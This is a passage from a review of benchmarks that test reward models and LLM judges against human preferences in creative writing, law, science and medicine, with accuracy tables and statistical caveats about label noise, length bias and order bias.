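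Some differences between genres are harder to attribute to chance. On English scripts, which have about 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and their average was 32%. The judges evidently shared a preference that the annotators did not have. RM-Mistral-7B scored 78.3% on the same genre. But every judge saw the same few scripts, so the pattern might not hold for other scripts. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% does not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 23. It may be an average over several runs or an error, which is another reason to repeat the test before relying on that model's results.

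A scorer that favours length could also gain some accuracy without judging style at all. The paper calls the paired responses length-matched, but the chosen English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, because a minority of chosen responses are very long (the standard deviation is 1,802 words for chosen responses and 593 for rejected ones). The 21 scorers don't include a rule that always picks the longer response, whose accuracy would have shown the size of this advantage.

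The pairs also differ in more than style. Under the guidelines, annotators give a score of 1 to responses that have awkward word choice or are in the wrong language, and the median rejected response in Chinese scored 1. Annotators must also check whether a response meets every explicit constraint in the prompt. The benchmark defines creative writing broadly enough to include CVs, meeting minutes and product manuals. Based on the published percentages, such functional and promotional writing makes up about 39% of the pairs.

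WritingPreferenceBench therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it states. Several popular reward models judge these pairs poorly, at least one scalar model does better than chance, and one generative model does much better than the rest for reasons nobody has established.

### Votes on Reddit

Trained annotators are expensive, so researchers have looked for larger sources of labels. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. It contains 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from stories posted later. People wrote the test stories, which average 550 words, whereas language models wrote all the responses in WritingPreferenceBench.

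Votes are weaker evidence than a direct comparison because a reader may vote for one story without seeing the other, and a story posted early has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore paired two stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the one with more votes had to lead by at least 25% of its own total. In 65% of these pairs, the story with more votes was longer, so the researchers removed pairs until it was shorter as often as it was longer.

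These rules made a large difference. One-billion-parameter models trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. Those trained without length balancing levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured the longer story. Both training sets had at least 395,000 pairs, about nine times as many as LitBench.

Even with the rules, some labels are close to random. If two equally popular stories, A and B, receive 24 votes between them, A will get 14 or more about 27% of the time, and a 14–10 result is enough for LitBench to label A the better story.

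Among judges not trained on LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on the test set, at 73.1%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored between 70% and 71%, while small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B scored around 60% or less. After training on LitBench, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%, and a generative model that gives its verdict without reasoning did almost as well.

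The trained models had seen tens of thousands of examples of this community's taste. To help the judges, Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, sometimes asking which story would receive more votes on Reddit, and chose the one that worked best for each family of models on 500 training pairs. A judge asked about votes is predicting a story's popularity, which may differ from the judge's own assessment of its quality.

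Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves to see what readers reward. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but they weren't typically ungrammatical. They also cite evidence that Reddit users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people vote partly for social reasons. A model with 78% accuracy has learned what this audience enjoys in a very short story, and it may score a slow or quiet one too low.

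The researchers tested whether the trained scalar model's judgments would carry over to other readers and other stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, crowd workers compared the stories the scalar model rated best and worst. There were 46 workers, from the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. They preferred the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41% of the time.

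The model did better here than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was at chance. But comparing the best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest tests for a reward model, so a 16-point margin is small. Stories from the same language model may be too similar for readers to strongly prefer one, or the crowd workers may have wanted something different from Reddit's voters. The 57% is also uncertain by about five points or more, because the workers made roughly 460 judgments on only 40 pairs.

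### What professional writers prefer

Professional writers may care about faults that ordinary readers overlook, such as clichés and needless explanation. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs that a language model wrote and professional writers then edited. Each original paragraph and its edited version form a preference pair, in which the edited version is presumably better. The researchers used 1,000 such pairs, along with quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions, and called their best model WQRM.

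They also assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark from five existing datasets. It contains 4,729 judgments but only 3,344 distinct pairs, because many pairs appear twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentage accuracy of WQRM, a general reward model (Skywork-8B), two LLM judges and Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text.

| Dataset | What it compares, and who decided which is better | Pairs | WQRM | Skywork-8B | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
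|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A published author's paragraph and an AI imitation; researchers assumed the author's was better | 560 | 99.8 | 90.3 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | A *New Yorker* story and AI stories on the same premise; three experts ranked them | 72 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP-test | An AI paragraph and edited versions of it; three writers ranked them | 603 | 72.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
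| Style Mimic | An acclaimed author's paragraph and a student's imitation; researchers assumed the author's was better | 150 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two AI responses; members of the public voted | 1,959 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The bottom row is an average that gives each dataset equal weight, whatever its size, and Synthetic Mirror raises it considerably. Without that dataset, WQRM averages 67.9% and Skywork-8B 53.0%. Pangram scores 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so a model can get a perfect score there by recognising AI text, without judging the quality of the writing. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose the AI imitation over the published author's paragraph more than nine times out of ten.

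Style Mimic compares a famous author's paragraph with a postgraduate creative writing student's attempt to reproduce it from a description of its content. People wrote both paragraphs, so detecting AI text does not help to choose between them. Skywork-8B scored the student's version higher in about two-thirds of cases. This fits the idea that reward models give higher scores to familiar phrasing, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody checked whether readers preferred the famous author's paragraph in every pair.

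WQRM's score of 67.3% on Style Mimic suggests that it learned more than how to detect AI text. But Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ten versions of their model, and the others scored from 36% to 67% on this dataset. They chose WQRM because it had the best average on the benchmark, so its results are probably slightly better than they would be on new data.

LAMP-test provides the most direct evidence about professional taste, because writers ranked every text in it. Skywork-8B scores close to chance on it, and both LLM judges score well below chance, which means the judges tended to prefer the versions that the writers ranked lower. WQRM scores 72.6%, but it was trained on other paragraphs from the same collection. Its score drops to 51.0% on LM Arena, where the public voted. Professional writers and the public may have different tastes, but the public's votes may also be very noisy, since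 no model in the study exceeded 60% on them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested WQRM on 100 new drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy written by two language models. They generated 20 edited versions of each draft, and nine professional writers ranked the original, a random edit and the edit with the highest WQRM score. WQRM's scores matched the writers' rankings in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% of those where its scores for the two versions differed by more than one point.

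When WQRM's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, compared with about 80% when the gap exceeded three points. The size of the gap therefore gives some indication of when WQRM's ranking is unreliable. Agreement with these writers was much higher than the 57% in LitBench's human study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the texts, readers and questions all differed.

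### Reasoning and newer judges

LitBench offers a cleaner test than WritingPreferenceBench of whether written reasoning helps, because Fein and colleagues trained generative models on the same pairs with and without it. Reasoning lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%. However, the models learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% as a judge on the same test, so they may have learned its mistakes too. Larger models lost less accuracy, reaching 74% with reasoning.

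Chakrabarty and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare two paragraphs. Training it to write an explanation as well raised its average accuracy across five datasets from 57.6% to 67.3%. Most of the gain came from Art or Artifice, where accuracy rose from 45% to 75%, and from Synthetic Mirror. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points or less.

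Reasoning models did no better than the other LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench, so the claim that judging creative writing requires reasoning has little support. Reasoning can help or hurt, depending on the model, the explanations it learns from and the texts it compares.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested more recent judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, as part of a larger benchmark called LongJudgeBench. They presented each pair in both orders, which gave 526 verdicts per judge, and averaged the results. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged 58%. Qwen3-32B scored 63.9% with its reasoning mode on and 61.6% with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs. Giving the judges a rubric barely changed the average, and accuracy did not fall as the responses got longer.

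Many of the judges changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the two responses. A judge that picks whichever response comes first, for instance, is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets exactly 50% on that pair. If s is the share of pairs on which a judge contradicts itself and a is its accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s)a + s/2.

Solving for a gives the last column of the table, on the assumption that every response from the judge contained a valid verdict.

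| Judge | Overall accuracy | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Implied accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
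| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

The same overall accuracy can therefore have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changes its verdict on most pairs when the order is swapped, but it is right on about 72% of the rest. Kimi-K2.6 is very consistent but often disagrees with the annotators. Asking for both orders and ignoring contradictory verdicts would make DeepSeek-V4-Flash much more accurate on the remaining pairs, but would leave 62% of pairs undecided. It would hardly help with Kimi-K2.6. This comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

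### Following instructions is easier to judge

Reward models do far better when the better text is the one that follows more of the prompt. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of comparison, W²Bench (called WEval in an earlier version of the paper). Each writing request has five requirements, such as a word limit, a rhetorical question or a particular closing sentence. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one response to the full request and four more to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. Each reward model then ranked the five responses against the full request, and the correct order ran from the fewest requirements removed to the most.

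This method doesn't involve judging quality, so a lifeless story that meets all five requirements ranks above a brilliant one that meets four. Creative writing and narrative is also only one of the benchmark's five task types, alongside plans, academic writing, discussion and practical documents.

The main measure is a rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A correlation of 0.754 therefore means that 87.7% of pairs are in the right order, since 87.7 − 12.3 = 75.4. The table shows each published correlation as the percentage of pairs in the right order.

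| Scorer | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar reward model) | 0.754 | 87.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar reward model) | 0.825 | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (LLM judge) | 0.936 | 96.8% |
| Ren and colleagues' own 7B reward model | 0.946 | 97.3% |
| Human annotators | 0.957 | 97.9% |

The human annotators reproduced the intended order almost perfectly, although their backgrounds were in computer science rather than writing. This suggests that the labels are reliable and that the task requires little literary judgment. Ren and colleagues' model has an advantage over the other scorers because they trained it on pairs made by removing requirements in the same way.

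When the researchers rebuilt the test with responses from GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-R1, the correlation for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.754 to 0.828, so even this fairly mechanical skill depends somewhat on which model wrote the responses.

### Why accuracy ranges from 50% to 80%

Reward models' accuracy seems to depend most on how the texts differ. Scalar models from the Skywork family rank about nine in ten pairs correctly when one response misses more requirements than the other, and when one paragraph is by a published author and the other is by an AI model. Their accuracy falls to 54% on professional writers' rankings of AI paragraphs and to 53% or less on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. These tests used different versions of Skywork, so the comparison is rough, but version differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

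Training on the right labels also helps, but mostly on texts and readers similar to those in the training data. With such training, the LitBench models beat the best untrained judge by 5 points on Reddit votes, and WQRM beat Skywork-8B by 18 points on professional rankings. In other settings, crowd workers preferred the AI story that the LitBench model scored highest only 57% of the time, and WQRM did no better than chance at predicting the public's votes.

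Disagreement between readers limits how high any accuracy can go. Suppose 70% of qualified readers prefer story A to story B, and three of them label the pair by majority vote. The label will favour A with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78.

A reward model that always picks the readers' favourite would then score only 78% on pairs like this one. If 90% of readers preferred A, the same model would score 97%. An accuracy of 78% may therefore be close to the best possible score on one dataset and mediocre on another. Researchers can tell which only if they measure how often a new reader agrees with the labels.

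This limit does not explain the low scores on WritingPreferenceBench. If RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B really reached 81.8% on the benchmark's English pairs, the labels are consistent enough for other models to do much better than 50%. Its score is the largest unexplained result in this area. Testing it on LitBench and on the professional writers' rankings would show whether it judges writing well more broadly or has an advantage specific to this benchmark, such as a preference for longer responses.

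## How well do they judge legal, scientific and other professional work?

Answers to professional questions should be easier to judge than fiction because they often contain errors that a qualified reader can identify, such as a misquoted statute or a wrong formula. In law, the most accurate judge, a large general language model, agrees with the labels 87% of the time, while the best scalar reward model reaches 78%. When scientists rate hypotheses about their own research, three leading reward models agree with them only 47% to 55% of the time.

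### A legal benchmark with five levels

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, sorted into five levels. The last column below shows how much longer the better response is on average.

| Level | Pairs | Example of a task | Extra length of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Recite an article of a statute | 3% |
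| Understanding | 228 | Extract a timeline of events from a case | 18% |
| Analysis | 377 | Identify the issues in dispute | 48% |
| Decision | 296 | Predict a prison sentence | 88% |
| Writing | 124 | Draft an indictment | 14% |

About 30 language models wrote the responses. Every task came with a reference answer, and annotators with legal knowledge used it to write a rubric. A simple rule scored the responses for three kinds of task, which supply 182 of the pairs. For instance, a predicted prison sentence lost one point out of 100 for every month it differed from the reference sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the other responses against the rubrics.

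The researchers then paired a response from the top half of the scores with one that scored at least 10% lower. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking these pairs, and the benchmark contains only those where the student agreed with the automatic preference.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of eight models. The researchers showed each pair to the LLM judges and the generative reward model in both orders and averaged the two results.

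| Model | Kind | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | LLM judge | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM judge | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
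| LegalOne-8B | LLM judge, trained on law | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | Generative | 68.2 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar, older | 67.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |

Scores on general benchmarks predict these results poorly. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model ranked 95% of RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, but the two models of that size in the series ranked only 70.9% and 78.1% of the legal pairs correctly.

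The largest general language models are much better legal judges than most models trained for judging. Huang and colleagues draw this conclusion about general models, but their comparison is mainly between large and small models. At equal size, preference training seems to help a little. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats a prompted Qwen3-8B by 2.4 points, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats a prompted Llama-3.1-8B by 3.5, and RM-R1 beats a prompted Qwen2.5-7B by 2.4. Each accuracy has a standard error of a little over one point, so none of these gains is certain on its own, but the trained model scores higher in all three comparisons.

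The starting model matters more. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models differ by 7.3 points, although they are the same size. The tasks are in Chinese, and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company, so some of this difference may come from language rather than legal knowledge.

RM-R1 does only slightly better on legal pairs than the model it started from, yet what seems to be the same RM-R1 model reached 81.8% on English creative-writing pairs. So whatever helped it with creative writing does not make it a good judge in general. Written reasoning made little difference on legal pairs either. Switching it on raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.9.

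### Knowing the law and judging an answer

LegalOne-8B is a model trained for legal reasoning. With reasoning switched off in both models, it scores higher than Qwen3-8B on legal knowledge (83.5% against 75.5%) but lower on writing (54.8% against 71.4%). The writing test has only 124 pairs, so a score of 54.8% is compatible with guessing.

One of the benchmark's own pairs shows how judging differs from solving. A company has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan, and the question is what the authority that imposed it should do. The rubric asks for three things:

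- a written demand that states the amount, the method of payment and the deadline;
- a surcharge of 3% of the fine per day, which may not exceed the fine itself;
- an application to the local court within three months, if the company neither challenges the decision in time nor complies.

The better response gives the 3% rate and the cap, but leaves out the three-month limit and what the demand should contain. The worse response, a tidy numbered list, describes the demand in more detail but says only that the surcharge is usually a certain proportion of the fine.

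A model that has learned the 3% rule can solve this part of the problem. To judge the pair, it also has to detect that the second response is vague about the rate, and give this more weight than the fuller description of the demand. Training a model to give correct answers doesn't directly teach it to compare incomplete answers.

Legal knowledge probably helps most when one response matches the statute and the other doesn't, as in many of the knowledge tasks. The writing tasks, by contrast, have prompts about 27 times as long, and the judge has to compare two long drafts that may each satisfy part of a rubric it isn't given.

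However, LegalOne is only one example. Its legal training may have damaged a more general skill, such as reading long documents, and a different law-trained model might judge writing well.

### What a reference answer adds

A judge that can see a correct answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. When Huang and colleagues gave several LLM judges the reference answer, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, close to the 86.9% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached without a reference. Claude's accuracy rose to 91.8% with one.

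Qwen3-14B gained 14 points on knowledge and 12 on understanding, but only about 3 each on analysis and writing. On writing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3 points and Kimi K2.5's by 5. This may be because there are many good ways to draft an indictment, and a model that has been shown one may penalise the others.

Some of the gain probably comes from how the researchers made the labels. The annotators based the rubrics on the reference answers, and Gemini scored most of the responses against those rubrics, so a judge with the reference answer is given part of the standard used to make the labels. Agreement with the benchmark may therefore have improved more than legal judgment did. Reference answers are also unavailable when a client asks a new question, so they are more useful for training, where a developer can choose questions that lawyers have already answered.

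Asking the judges to write their own rubric before comparing the responses did not have the same effect. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four of the five judges and fell by 9 points for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics were too generic, covering qualities like clarity and completeness instead of the specific legal points.

### Training on legal preferences

Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal reward models. They sampled six responses to each question from two language models, used GPT-5.2 to score them against a reference answer, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This gave about 39,000 pairs. Of these, 6,000 came from LegalDelta, a dataset for training models to solve legal problems, and the rest came from judicial exams. The table shows the overall accuracy of two starting models on the benchmark.

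| How the model judges | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted as an LLM judge | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Scalar reward model, 6,000 legal pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 legal pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative reward model, 6,000 legal pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 legal pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

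The paper describes the gains from training as limited and inconsistent, which fits Qwen3-8B better than Qwen2.5-7B. The scalar versions of Qwen3-8B did worse than the same model when prompted, and its best generative version gained about 3 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7 points from scalar training, more than it gained from a reference answer. Trained as scalar reward models on the full dataset, both models scored about 73%, so the training data may have limited them more than their own abilities did.

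There are good reasons to suspect the training data. More than 80% of the training pairs came from exam questions, which make up only 4% of the benchmark. The best and worst of six responses may also differ in obvious ways, so a model can learn to tell them apart without the finer distinctions it needs for the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained on millions of general pairs, beats the legal scalar model built on Qwen3-8B by 5 points.

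Other researchers had already used LegalDelta to improve language models' answers to legal questions. However, a scalar score derived from it for Qwen3-8B was 7 points less accurate than the verdicts the model gave when prompted. This is further evidence that what helps a model solve legal problems may not help it judge the answers.

### How much the legal labels can show

Keeping only the pairs on which a student agreed with the automatic preference makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. Suppose half of the original pairs are easy and half are hard, and the automatic scorer and the student are each right on 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easy pairs and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones. Hard pairs then make up 36% of the benchmark instead of 50%. Nearly a third of the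 labels on the remaining hard pairs (0.16 / 0.52 = 31%) are still wrong, because the scorer and the student made the same mistake.

Gemini's errors and the students' errors may not be independent. If a draft cites a rule that sounds right but does not exist, both may miss it. For the writing tasks, the students could also read Gemini's reasons for its scores, which may have influenced their verdicts.

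Huang and colleagues had annotators judge 5% of the pairs again in a double-blind check. Two annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time (84% without ties), and an annotator agreed with the automatic preference 80% of the time (86% without ties). This much disagreement limits what an accuracy above 80% can show.

The figures for individual levels are very uncertain because they seem to be based on few pairs. Annotators agreed on 64.7% of the analysis pairs, which fits 11 out of 17, and on 96.2% of the writing pairs, which fits 25 out of 26. The high agreement on writing is surprising, since those documents are the longest and most open-ended, and Gemini's explanations may partly account for it.

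Length is another concern, because the better response is a third longer overall and almost twice as long in the decision tasks. All six scalar reward models do better on analysis and decision, where the better response is much longer, than on knowledge, where the lengths are almost equal. The eight best LLM judges do better on knowledge. This difference could arise partly because the scalar models give longer responses higher scores, but their smaller size would also help to explain it, since small models probably store fewer statutes. As with WritingPreferenceBench, the published results don't include a comparison with a rule that chooses by length alone.

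The LegalRewardBench ranking does seem to have some practical meaning. Huang and colleagues had ten of the models choose among four responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 100 questions from two other Chinese legal benchmarks, and the higher-ranked models generally chose better responses. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B raised it to 52.4, while the score with the older Skywork model was 50.9. These differences are small for a sample of only 100 questions, and some of LegalRewardBench's tasks come from one of the two benchmarks.

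### Rephrasing technical questions

The two responses in a legal pair usually differ in both style and substance, so the results can't show how much each contributes to the score. *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two effects. It uses 43 documents on US railway safety rules, which include 147 questions written by experts. One is whether a railway has to report an accident in which a driver hit a signal stand at a crossing when no train was there.

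The researchers had GPT-4o write thousands of new questions about the documents, then told it to rephrase them in the experts' style without changing their meaning. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, scored each question as a response to the request "Please generate a question from the passage above." Rephrasing sharply raised the scores from both models, and the Nemotron model scored the rephrased questions higher than the experts' own.

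The increase is fairly good evidence that style affects the score, because a question and its rephrased version belong to the same passage, so the prompt-dependent offset c(x) cancels. The offset may not cancel in the comparison with the experts' questions, which can belong to other passages.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether reward models detect technical content, because the researchers did not change the content while keeping the style fixed. Reward models also normally score answers, not questions. GPT-4o may sometimes have made a question clearer or more specific by rephrasing it, which would partly justify a higher score.

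Shahgir and colleagues measured usefulness separately by training a small search model on the questions from each of three generation methods and testing how often its first result was the right passage for an expert's question. The model succeeded 24.0% of the time without this training, and 27.6%, 31.1% and 37.0% of the time after training on questions from the three methods. The reward models' scores did not reflect these differences. The test did not include the rephrased questions, so it cannot show whether rephrasing made the questions more useful.

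### Scientists' judgments of ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested reward models against the opinions of scientists. They extracted the central problem from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. Each preprint's authors received five of these hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

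The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs. The same scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, so it doesn't matter if some scientists are stricter than others. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 pairs not used for training, except in the last row, which covers only biology.

| Scorer | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 51% | 51% | 47% |
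| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (LLM judge) | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 (LLM judge) | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research (LLM judge with web search) | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |

The general reward models score close to chance, although the 55% for probability is unlikely to be luck with 5,000 pairs. The same model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, correctly ranks 91% of pairs in which one response misses more of the prompt's requirements, and 78% of the legal pairs, whose labels follow a rubric. It seems to become less accurate as the labels depend less on explicit requirements and more on an expert's own judgment.

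A single score could not match all three ratings, because scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable but less novel. A score that rises with this resemblance will tend to match the first two ratings but not the third. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by training a reward model with a separate output for each quality.

The LLM judges in the table compared two hypotheses directly. They did much worse when they rated each hypothesis separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 53% to 30% on novelty. A score so far below 50% suggests that it often gave both hypotheses the same rating and got no credit. If it tied on 43% of the pairs and was right on 53% of the others, its accuracy would be 0.57 × 0.53 = 30%. In direct comparisons, the judges' verdicts changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic.

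Training on scientists' ratings helped far more than legal training did. In biology, the trained model reached 69% on novelty, and a similar model for social science reached 64%. One likely reason is that the science models learned from experts' judgments of the same kind of text they later scored, while Huang and colleagues' models learned mostly from GPT-5.2's scores for exam answers.

Bao and colleagues also point out that two peer reviewers agree only 61% of the time about which of two conference papers is better, and that their model exceeds this. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged finished papers by other people, whereas the scientists judged short hypotheses related to their own work. A better comparison would have a second scientist in the same field rate the same hypotheses.

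The ratings also reflect personal taste, since scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even when they rated the quality equally. *TIGER* (2026) tries to learn this taste by training a separate reward model for each researcher, including two doctoral researchers who each rated 2,000 ideas. It tests whether each model predicts its researcher's ratings better than a model trained on someone else's ratings.

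### Literature questions, reports and code

Researchers disagree with automatic judges about answers to scientific questions too. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a website where researchers ask questions about the literature in their field and vote for the better of two answers with citations. The site removes headings, bold text and lists so that formatting influences the vote less. It has collected over 20,000 votes, and its first 102 participants came from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences.

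The best automatic judge, o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time. The judges did worse on hypotheses, but inconsistent votes may limit how high any judge could score. *LitReview Arena* (2026) collects similar evidence for literature reviews and turns experts' comparisons into a fixed test with separate results for each dimension of quality.

Experts agree much more when they check specific claims than when they choose a favourite. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each calling for a report of several pages. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote between 15 and 60 criteria for it. One criterion for a task about financing vaccines, for example, is that the report must state that breaching a liquidity policy could harm the fund's credit rating. The professionals then marked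 whether each of three AI reports met each criterion, which produced 7,347 verdicts.

When two other experts repeated 1,127 of these verdicts, the agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. LLM judges were less reliable. The best overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" verdicts, however common each is. It scored 87.3 in physics, 82.6 in consulting, 71.9 in finance and 70.2 in chemistry.

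No judge in the study scored higher than 70.2 in chemistry, where Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 69.3. In physics, GPT-5 scored 90.2 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. The judges saw only the report and the criterion, not the original task, so some chemistry criteria may depend on information they did not have, which could explain why the stronger judges had so little advantage. The chemistry labels may also be inconsistent. A simple lack of chemistry knowledge seems a less likely explanation, because the stronger judges should then have done noticeably better.

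ProfBench tests judges on individual criteria, not on choosing the better of two reports. A judge could get every criterion right and still miss a serious error that no criterion covers. ProfBench also tests LLM judges rather than scalar reward models, and all the judges it tests date from 2025 or earlier.

Tests of code don't measure how easily another programmer could understand and maintain it. To help assess this, Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked the annotators of the 8,857 code pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference to also check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Agreement between these annotators is high (a weighted kappa of 0.897), but the researchers calculated it after filtering out disagreement. The dataset doesn't measure how accurately reward models judge code that an experienced engineer would have to maintain.

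None of these studies measures scalar reward models separately against experts' preferences in finance, consulting, engineering or software. In law, the human-checked evidence covers only Chinese tasks. Huang and colleagues cite one other legal benchmark, but its labels come entirely from LLM judges. The Chinese results may not carry over to common-law countries such as England or the United States. Lawyers there often have to argue from earlier cases, and judging their answers requires knowing whether those cases exist and support the argument.

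## Can clinicians' preferences stand for the quality of medical answers?

A reward model for medicine may predict clinicians' preferences badly, or it may predict them well when those preferences overlook something that could harm a patient. Better training can make the predictions more accurate, but an accurate model will still repeat any oversight in the preferences.

Suppose one answer in each pair is safer. Clinicians choose it in a share v of pairs, and a reward model makes the same choice as the clinicians in a share q. If their errors are independent, the reward model picks the safer answer in a share

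qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

of pairs. With v = 0.9 and q = 0.7, this is 66%. Perfect prediction would raise it to 90%. If clinicians' choices had nothing to do with safety (v = 0.5), the model would pick the safer answer half the time, however well it predicted them. Most medical tests of judges and reward models measure q. Measuring v requires a standard other than the choice itself.

### Predicting what clinicians prefer

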